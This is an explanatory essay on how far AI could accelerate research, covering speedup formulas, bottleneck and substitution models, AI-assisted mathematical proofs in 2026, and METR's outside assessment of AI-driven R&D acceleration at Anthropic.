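# How much AI could speed up intellectual progress: ten-fold, hundred-fold or thousand-fold

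## What would run ten, a hundred or a thousand times faster

Research in science, mathematics and engineering has always depended on how fast people work. AI systems now do a growing share of that work, and economists, philosophers and AI developers have estimated how much faster knowledge and technology would advance once AI could do most of it. Their estimates range from less than ten-fold to more than a thousand-fold, partly because they disagree about the world and partly because they use the same name for different quantities.

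The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual task could design a better machine than itself, since designing machines is an intellectual task. He wrote that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, divides this process into AI writing better AI software, AI designing better chips, and AI using robots to build more chips.

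For decades this was a subject for theorists. It became a practical one when AI companies set out to automate their own research, and OpenAI now aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Donald Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the rate at which AI progress accelerates matters because it determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase.

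### Speedup of progress and labour uplift

A field's progress has sped up ten-fold if it makes in one year the advances that would have taken ten years at its pace before AI assistance. A speedup figure means little without a named field and period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated how likely it was that the field of AI would soon make, in two years, advances equal to those of the six years from 2018 to 2024, an average speedup of three-fold. Their estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI systems beat human researchers at month-long projects.

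*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, describes an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. This loose description fits both a six-fold speedup (three years of advances in six months) and a 120-fold one (ten years in one month).

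Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the work that researchers get done, as if each of them had that many times more hours. It normally exceeds the speedup of progress, because research uses up other things besides researchers' time. In AI the main one is compute, the computing power on which researchers train models and run experiments. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR who was writing in his own name, passes on a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

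speedup of AI progress = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, doubling the pace of progress takes an uplift of about 3.5, and a ten-fold speedup takes about 66. An uplift of 1,000 speeds up progress only about 45-fold. The exponents are a guess, and nobody has tested them at such high uplifts, but the gap between uplift and overall pace already matters. Anthropic watches for a sustained doubling of its overall pace that it can attribute to AI. On this formula, its researchers would then be working as though they were about 3.5 times faster, which Kwa thinks would require AI to do more than 90% of the coding.

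The gap is even wider in self-reports. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median three-fold increase in their speed but only a 1.4-fold to two-fold increase in the value of their work. Some of the extra output is work that nobody would have bothered with before, such as a tool Kwa describes from his own office that draws the dependencies between the tasks in a project. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the same pattern. Staff using the company's best internal model estimated their productivity at about 12 times normal, while benchmark scores rose at about twice the old rate.

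A single AI's thinking speed is different from the speed of intellectual progress. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person would still have to wait about three months for a new leading model to finish training, if training took as long as it does now.

Inventions also have to reach people. AI might design a vaccine in days, as Chan and colleagues point out, but someone must still manufacture it, ship it and give it to each recipient. They allow that even AI systems better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulators all take time. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) leave open the possibility that AI will be a "normal technology", with effects about as large as those of the internet and slow enough for societies to adapt. That could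 happen even with a very high speedup in the laboratory, because the speedup of progress counts advances when researchers make them, not when others adopt them.

### Peak and average

The same history can yield very different speedup figures, depending on whether the speedup is measured over a week or a decade. Chan and colleagues, for example, suppose that AI has taken over all AI research, that the automated workforce grows in step with the quality of its software, and that nothing else slows progress. In their scenario, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, about 17 months in, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

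Nine doublings at the old pace would have taken 40.5 months, so the average speedup over those 17 months is about 2.4. The model's ten-fold speedup applies only to its last few weeks.

Forethought expects a burst of progress when AI takes over a line of research, but progress may also slow afterwards if each improvement does too little to help produce the next. A field that ran at a hundred times the old pace for one year and at the old pace for nine would make 109 years of progress in a decade, an average speedup of about eleven-fold. A field that ran five times faster for nine years and 55 times faster for one would make 100 years of progress, a similar average of ten-fold.

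### The bottleneck rule

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, including ten weeks of waiting for an experiment that nobody can speed up. If AI makes the other 90 weeks of work ten times faster, they shrink to nine, so the project takes 19 weeks and the speedup is about 5.3. If AI makes that work a thousand times faster, it takes about 15 hours, but the project still takes just over ten weeks, a speedup of about 9.9. The speedup can't exceed ten however fast the work becomes, because the ten-week wait remains.

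The computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward the general rule in 1967, for programs that run on many processors at once. In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) it appears with AI agents in the place of processors. Write s for the bottleneck share, the share of the old research time that AI cannot shorten, and n for the factor by which AI speeds up everything else:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

As n grows without limit, the speedup approaches 1/s.

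| Bottleneck share | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

If a line of work used to take ten years, a ten-fold speedup requires all the waiting that AI cannot shorten to fit into one year. A hundred-fold speedup leaves about five weeks for it, and a thousand-fold speedup less than four days. Even then, the work reaches these ceilings only if everything else takes no time at all, which is why the speedups in the middle of the table are so much lower. With a bottleneck share of 1% and everything else running a hundred times faster, the overall speedup is about 50-fold.

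The rule holds only while the bottleneck share stays constant, and researchers have reasons to shrink it. Training runs for leading AI models can last three months or more, but Chan and colleagues note that developers can also keep improving a finished model with shorter rounds of further training. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), similarly argue that in laboratory science, AI systems could reanalyse existing data, and people freed from desk work could run more experiments in parallel until robots take over. These changes would reduce the number of slow experiments a discovery has to wait for, though each experiment would still take as long.

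### Elasticity of substitution

Amdahl's rule treats the steps of research like left and right shoes, in Kwa's comparison, because more of one is useless without more of the other. Butter and margarine are the opposite case, since one can easily replace the other. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero for the shoes and large for butter and margarine. In research, the question is how far extra thinking can replace experiments or other slow steps that AI cannot speed up.

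Kwa uses a standard economic formula for this. In the symbols above it reads:

speedup = [(1 − s) × n^(σ−1) + s]^(1/(σ−1))

Set σ to zero and the exponents become −1, which turns the expression into 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n). The bottleneck rule is therefore the case of no substitution at all. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reached the matching ceiling from a model in which research consists of many separate tasks. If people must still do a share s of the tasks, output cannot exceed (1/s)^(1/(1−σ)) times what people would produce alone, however many AI researchers work on the rest. With a bottleneck share of 10%, the two formulas give these figures:

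| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup when the other 90% goes 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 61 | 100 |
| 0.61 (the value Tadepalli uses) | 108 | 367 |
| 1 | 501 | none |

Raising σ from zero to one half squares the maximum speedup. If AI can't speed up a tenth of research, the maximum rises from ten-fold to a hundred-fold, so people who agree on that tenth can still reach very different estimates because they assume different values of σ.

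Kwa found some evidence against the strict rule in Anthropic's figures for code. In the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If code were useful only in fixed proportion to the rest of the work, rational researchers would at most have doubled their code, since any more would have been useless without more of the other work. From the eight-fold rise he infers a σ of at least 0.5. His colleague Nate Rush doubts the eight-fold figure, since AI writes wordier code and some of it has little value, and suggests that the real increase may be nearer 2.5-fold, which is still slightly above two. The inference concerns only two kinds of desk work, so it does not show whether thought can replace a clinical trial. Even for AI research, Chan and colleagues call the evidence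 mixed on whether a shortage of compute for experiments would hold progress back.

### The parallel penalty

So far n has stood for how much faster work goes, but AI companies can also add workers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched top human researchers at today's running costs, the compute a single leading developer has today could run the equivalent of millions of such researchers. These companies now employ thousands of people.

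Adding researchers in parallel speeds up progress less than proportionally, because they duplicate one another's work and some problems have to be solved in sequence. Economists model this by raising the number of researchers to an exponent, λ. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times faster, and a thousand times as many make it about 32 times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, which gives about 178-fold for a thousand times the researchers. They also suggest that λ may fall as the workforce grows, because researchers would take up the most divisible problems first. Larger teams also have to spend more effort on coordination. Under Brooks's law, a rule of thumb from software projects, the burden of communication grows with the square of the team's size, since ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950.

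Estimates for AI research itself do not settle the exponent. The published central estimates that Chan and colleagues use average 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. That is hard to believe as a general rule. Compute was growing quickly over the same years, and they caution that some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger machines. They add that economists have checked these models only against growth of a few per cent a year.

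### Diminishing returns

Ideas also get harder to find as a field advances. Genewein and colleagues cite a figure that keeping up Moore's law, the steady rise in the power of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the equation economists commonly use, the growth rate of technology is proportional to E^λ / A^β, where E is research effort, A is the level of technology, and β measures how quickly the work gets harder. For the whole economy between 1930 and 2015, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of 3.1, leaving aside the parallel penalty (λ = 1). Each doubling of the level of technology then multiplies the effort needed to keep up the same growth rate by 2^3.1, or about 8.6.

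This affects how long a speedup can last. Bloom and his co-authors also found that research effort grew by about 4.3% a year over that period, so if progress was steady, difficulty grew at the same rate. If AI multiplied research effort by ten once and held it there, progress would at first run ten times faster. Difficulty would also rise ten times faster, adding 43% of its starting level every year. After one year the speedup would have fallen to 10/1.43, or about seven. After ten years it would be below two, and the economy would have made about 39 years of progress at the old pace, an average speedup of less than four-fold. To hold the pace at ten, research effort would have to keep growing about ten times as fast as it did in the twentieth century.

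Human populations cannot grow like that, but an AI workforce might, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software again. The same calculation looks less daunting for AI software, where Chan and colleagues use a β of about 1.0, meaning that each doubling in quality only doubles the effort needed for the next. Economists try to measure whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty using the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above one and slows down if it is below one.

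## Mathematics in 2026, a field that needs no laboratory

Mathematics comes closer than any other field to a clean test of a very large speedup. Mathematicians' work is almost all thinking, with no waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover, so the bottleneck share should be close to zero. If AI can speed up any field a hundred-fold, mathematics should be among the first. In 2026 AI systems proved a series of results that forecasters had expected to be years away.

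Mathematical claims are also easier to check than claims in other sciences. A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. People still have to judge whether the theorem in the file matches the problem it is meant to solve, and whether it is new or important. Writing proofs in this form was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently, according to Cook (2026) in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, but AI models can now do it in hours.

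### From ten test problems to Navier–Stokes

In February OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, ten research-level problems that specialists had set to test whether AI could write proofs that experts can check. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contains OpenAI's attempts at all ten. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company said after hearing from experts that at least five were probably correct, but one it had been confident about was wrong.

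In May another OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points can lie exactly one unit apart. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean proof for each result. The company said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. Experts who worked through the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting proofs used recent ideas from other mathematicians without proper credit. Lean could not have caught this because it checks only a proof's logic.

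The next problem was much more famous. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and since the 1930s mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September OpenAI announced that the speed can become infinite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 AI agents working at the same time on an unreleased model. They had a proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agent, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

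The figure of 88 hours leaves out much of the work behind the proof. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had spent years developing the strategy. By 2023 they had shown that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, break down when an irregular outside force acts on the fluid. The remaining step was to do the same with a smooth force, which the agents did for Navier–Stokes. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI's staff also helped by starting agents on every open Millennium problem, moving them to Navier–Stokes when a related problem was solved, and passing the best ideas between groups of agents.

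OpenAI proved the version of the problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official rules allow. Lean has confirmed the proof, but mathematicians were still working through the 166-page paper when Science News published *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. Credit for the result is disputed. Twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced closely related results, obtained partly with the help of OpenAI's models, and Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from their work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw it, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

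### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of mathematical proofs, grouped into 372 families of related results, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Most of the manuscripts came from one fixed procedure that used about as much computing power per result as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI did not publish its prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much expert guidance they contained.

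The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, from theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. OpenAI's advisory panel of mathematicians said the batch solved "hundreds" of open questions but did not endorse the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Outside mathematicians had not yet verified many of the findings.

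The first corrections came within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point, and people have to check the rest by reading them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the prime numbers are spread along the number line as evenly as possible. Mathematicians have since proved large parts of number theory by assuming a generalised version of this. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website saying that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved both versions. He released the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean. The work started in earnest on 6 October and reached its breakthrough on 15 November, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*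 (2026).

Alpöge built on the method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to settle a comparable question in a simpler setting that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov used a tool from calculus that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced it with transformations applied one after another, and that Claude found how many the proof required. He also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and that his own summary of Claude's steps "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

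Outside checks have gone further for this result than for any of the earlier ones. One day after the announcement, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the statement and the proof. They ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an invalid proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the theorem in the files is the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it, and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

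On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein checked the short version too. By 1 December two accounts in ordinary mathematical language had appeared, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that AI had done much of the writing and that no independent mathematician had fully reviewed either account. The Clay Institute will not consider a prize until at least two years after publication, and then only if mathematicians generally accept the proof.

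### How many times faster?

Dividing the 167 years for which the Riemann hypothesis stood open by the six weeks that Alpöge and Claude needed gives a speedup of about 1,450, which means very little because many experts hardly worked on the problem, having no clear way into it. A better comparison uses the date when people expected a solution. Some forecasters had said 2035, and in October the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that people and AI together might manage it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. If six weeks of work brought the proof forward by 9 to 24 years, the speedup on this problem was between 80-fold and 200-fold. But people picked this problem after AI had solved it, so a fair estimate for the whole field has to include the problems that AI has not solved.

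Cunningham and Rush (2026), in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, tried to measure this more systematically for METR. They used AI agents to gather and analyse public records of discoveries in mathematics, cyber security and algorithms, looking for a change in pace around January 2026. They warn that mistakes probably remain. The study came out on 14 August, so it does not include results from September onwards.

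They found the sharpest acceleration in cybersecurity. The table scales up their counts of newly disclosed software flaws to a full year and compares them with 2025.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 so far | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share that disclosures credit to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39, to 5 August | 10.9 times | 46% |
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36, to 24 June | 8.3 times | 42% |
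| Firefox | 210 | 342, to 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927, to 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The number of more serious flaws generally rose by less. Cunningham and Rush also cite the security firm Vulncheck, which counted 45% more disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers are known to have used. Attacks can come long after a flaw is found, so this gap may narrow.

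The researchers found no clear acceleration in algorithms across the seven series they tracked, which include the strength of the chess program Stockfish, the speed of a commercial optimisation program and the time it takes to train a small language model called nanoGPT. AI contributed to the nanoGPT records, but its five entries account for a fairly small share of the total gain. The researchers call the lack of clear acceleration a puzzle. They suggest that people may have spent far more on AI searches for security flaws than on other problems, that some problems may suit AI better, or that companies may be keeping better algorithms secret.

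Mathematics came in between, though the researchers found its likely acceleration hard to measure. Their best evidence comes from lists of open problems drawn up in advance, since nobody could choose those problems to suit an AI. Mathematicians settled 13 problems on the mathematician Ben Green's list between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In the eight months after he revised the list in December 2025, they settled three more (counting half of a two-part problem as one), two of them with AI. That is about two and a half times the old rate, but if solutions had kept arriving at random at the old rate, there would have been about a one in eight chance of three or more in eight months.

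### Theorems, open problems or new theory

The size of the speed-up depends heavily on what one counts. New combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 a month to 743, but more papers need not mean more mathematics. In June, *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers contained no more results than before and that errors in theorems had not declined.

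Counting theorems proved makes the effect look larger. If each of OpenAI's 4,000 problems took three hours of computing, the evaluation took 12,000 hours, about six years of one person's working time, and produced 372 families of results. Yet 722 manuscripts is only as many as mathematicians posted to arXiv in combinatorics alone in two ordinary months of 2025. A company can raise this count almost as much as it likes by giving its models more problems, whether or not anyone wants the answers.

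Mathematicians solved one Millennium problem in the 26 years from 2000 to 2025, and in 2026 AI systems appear to have solved two, which is about fifty times the old rate. Three problems are too few to estimate the speedup for mathematics as a whole, but they do show that it isn't limited to easy questions that people had neglected. Green's list points to a much smaller speedup, but it stops in August, before OpenAI started training the model that solved Navier–Stokes.

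The speed-up is smallest if one counts new theory. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, published in August, the philosopher Toby Ord describes automation as moving up through different kinds of mathematical work. Calculators took over arithmetic, software took over most algebra, and AI is now taking over proof. He argues that mathematicians still have to do the higher-level work of asking the right questions and opening new fields.

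Ord points out that more possible mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that went through them, proving one every microsecond, would not reach the unit-distance problem before the stars burned out. Somebody therefore has to find the good questions without going through the bad ones first, and developers have no automatic test for a good question that they could use to train an AI. Ord also thinks that work inside an existing field soon brings diminishing returns, because mathematicians prove most of the deep and approachable theorems in the first few decades. New fields provide new theorems of that kind. He notes that someone could have explained higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of it for two thousand years.

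He saw very little evidence that AI could do either of these things, though he acknowledged that it might learn quickly. On this measure, the speedup in 2026 was close to one. The Riemann proof may complicate his view. Rubinstein's account of the proof connects prime numbers with elliptic curves and other objects in a way that surprised people, and Axiom Math says it has already extended the method to a wider family of functions. That extension relies on three outside theorems, and nobody has yet confirmed that Axiom Math's code states them correctly. If the extension holds up, other mathematicians can build on the method as well as the answer, which is much of what they want from a theory.

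### Is mathematics a preview of AI research?

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) quotes Ord and draws the opposite lesson. He replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to ask powerful questions or found new fields. He thinks this matters more for AI research than for mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand, and proven conjectures alone have limited value to them. AI companies want training methods that work, and they have made most of their progress without much theory, so the equivalent of working through a long list of conjectures would be enormously valuable to them.

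Patel also thinks that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is best at, where persistence and wide reading turn up results that people have overlooked. He cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. Many researchers had already identified its central idea. From this and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks has about doubled, Patel concludes that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months.

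His point about goals is persuasive, but checking works differently in the two fields. One of Sutherland's checkers went through the entire Riemann proof in about three minutes and another in under half an hour. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers have to train a model, which takes computing power and, at full scale, months. Small models are much quicker to test, and Cunningham and Rush's results with them count against Patel. In the nanoGPT contest, anyone can try an idea with little computing power, the score is a single number, and people have used a great deal of AI. Patel's avalanche should have shown up there early, but by August progress had not clearly sped up. Patel could fairly answer that the strongest models came later, and that companies have good reason to hide their best methods.

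### Understanding as the bottleneck

As AI makes proofs easier to produce, mathematicians spend more time reading them. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", and he apologised for publishing one of their papers in a state he described as slop. After OpenAI's October release, the Association for Human Mathematics asked researchers to stop working with the company and described the publication of more than 700 files at once as a display of power. Tao shared the association's statement, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

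Slow reading limits the overall speedup in the same way as a slow experiment. Suppose mathematicians take ten years to find a proof and two more to absorb and accept it. If AI finds the proof in six weeks, the total falls from twelve years to just over two, a speedup of less than six-fold. If AI found the proof in an afternoon, the total would still be about two years.

AI can shorten the reading as well. Anthropic's team removed 99.6% of the Riemann code within five days, and Rubinstein, with help from three AI models, has explained the central argument in 15 steps. But the complete argument is still long, and a specialist reading ten pages a day would need almost four months to finish the shorter of the two written accounts.

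How much this delay matters depends on what people want from a proof. Every theorem that mathematicians had proved by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis now holds without that assumption, and they can use those theorems without following Alpöge's argument. Other benefits depend on understanding the proof. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that a proof people understood would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

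## AI research at Anthropic in 2026, measured at about twice the old pace

AI companies keep most of their research secret, and until late 2026 outsiders had little more than the companies' own accounts of how much AI was speeding it up. On 5 November METR published an assessment of Anthropic that drew on internal data and interviews. METR concluded that by October the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

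The estimate covers only "well-specified tasks", such as coding problems with a right answer, whose results are easy to grade. METR called the uncertainty high and wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the data it could see (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors). The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, past improvements in software efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. Anthropic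 held back a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

In return, Anthropic could redact any information not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In the statement that ETV Bharat published, he argued that explaining what drives the speedup would show others how to achieve it and increase the risks that worry METR.

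Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and even with access to the evidence, researchers at both organisations remain unsure how to put it together.

### The benchmark index

Outsiders can examine the benchmark part of the case in detail. The research group Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single number. Anthropic has its own version, called AECI, which it applies to unreleased models as well as public ones. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The recent trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay,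 2026) on the forum LessWrong. That implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out. The results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, but nearly all were close to two, Luisa Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Anthropic's document for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that three of these finished training between July and October.

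Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors. Larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability, whereas faster research should keep producing gains. After allowing for that jump, Toby Ord finds that the same scores rose only about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the points well. At a rate of 1.4, Anthropic would have made about 17 months of progress in the past year, compared with about 23 months at 1.9.

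AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the benchmark scores are only the part Anthropic left in the public version. METR does say the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. His reply is reasonable, but nobody outside the two organisations can judge how much weight the redacted evidence deserves.

METR also got a lower figure, an acceleration of 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its position, so that part of the gain was catching up, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to test the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli was convinced.

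Benchmark progress has also nearly doubled its pace before without AI doing most of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers introduced reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Most of METR's baseline falls after that change, so Anthropic's acceleration comes on top of it. Still, a new training method can speed up progress just as a more productive workforce can. METR adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. The public scores support a speedup of between 1.4 and 2 times, and the case for the upper end rests mostly on material that Anthropic removed.

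### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would make research at Anthropic about 1.8 times as fast. If Ord's figure is right and the same share applies, AI makes it about 1.3 times as fast.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but the growth did not speed up. METR thinks that causes such as new staff, new data or a research breakthrough probably played a large part in starting the acceleration in late 2025, but they do not explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits AI assistance, because the change began around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. Anthropic redacted most of the remaining reasons for the 80% figure.

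The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano are more cautious. According to the writer Ramez Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, they found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. The two findings are partly compatible, since METR firmly rules out only training compute as an explanation, and a growing company also buys more of other things.

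Staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly as an assistant. One said they had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". METR also saw some signs that AI working without human help will soon matter more.

Anthropic has tried to measure AI's role in its research with an R&D Automation Index, which runs from AL0, where AI takes no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the task by itself. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude worked at AL4 on less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026 and on 26% in August. It was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work but did not reach full autonomy in any area. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for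 such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% of work that Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, then by the bottleneck rule researchers would work only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Most of the gain that METR measured therefore has to come from the larger share of work that people and AI do together.

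### What staff say about their own speed

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, their estimate for the most capable internal model was 12-fold, double what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and a gain in one person's output does not carry over to the whole company. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers of this kind.

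Controlled experiments would be better, but they are hard to run now that AI use is so common. In early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR repeated the study with newer tools (METR 2026) and believes that developers had become faster by early 2026. It calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the change, partly because it had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. It also could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

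The word "productive" is unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticized Anthropic for publishing an earlier four-fold figure without explaining what it meant or how carefully the answers were collected. A researcher who reports a 12-fold gain may mean that a typical task takes a twelfth of the time, or may also be counting extra low-value tasks.

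Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the eight-fold rise in merged code per engineer also almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

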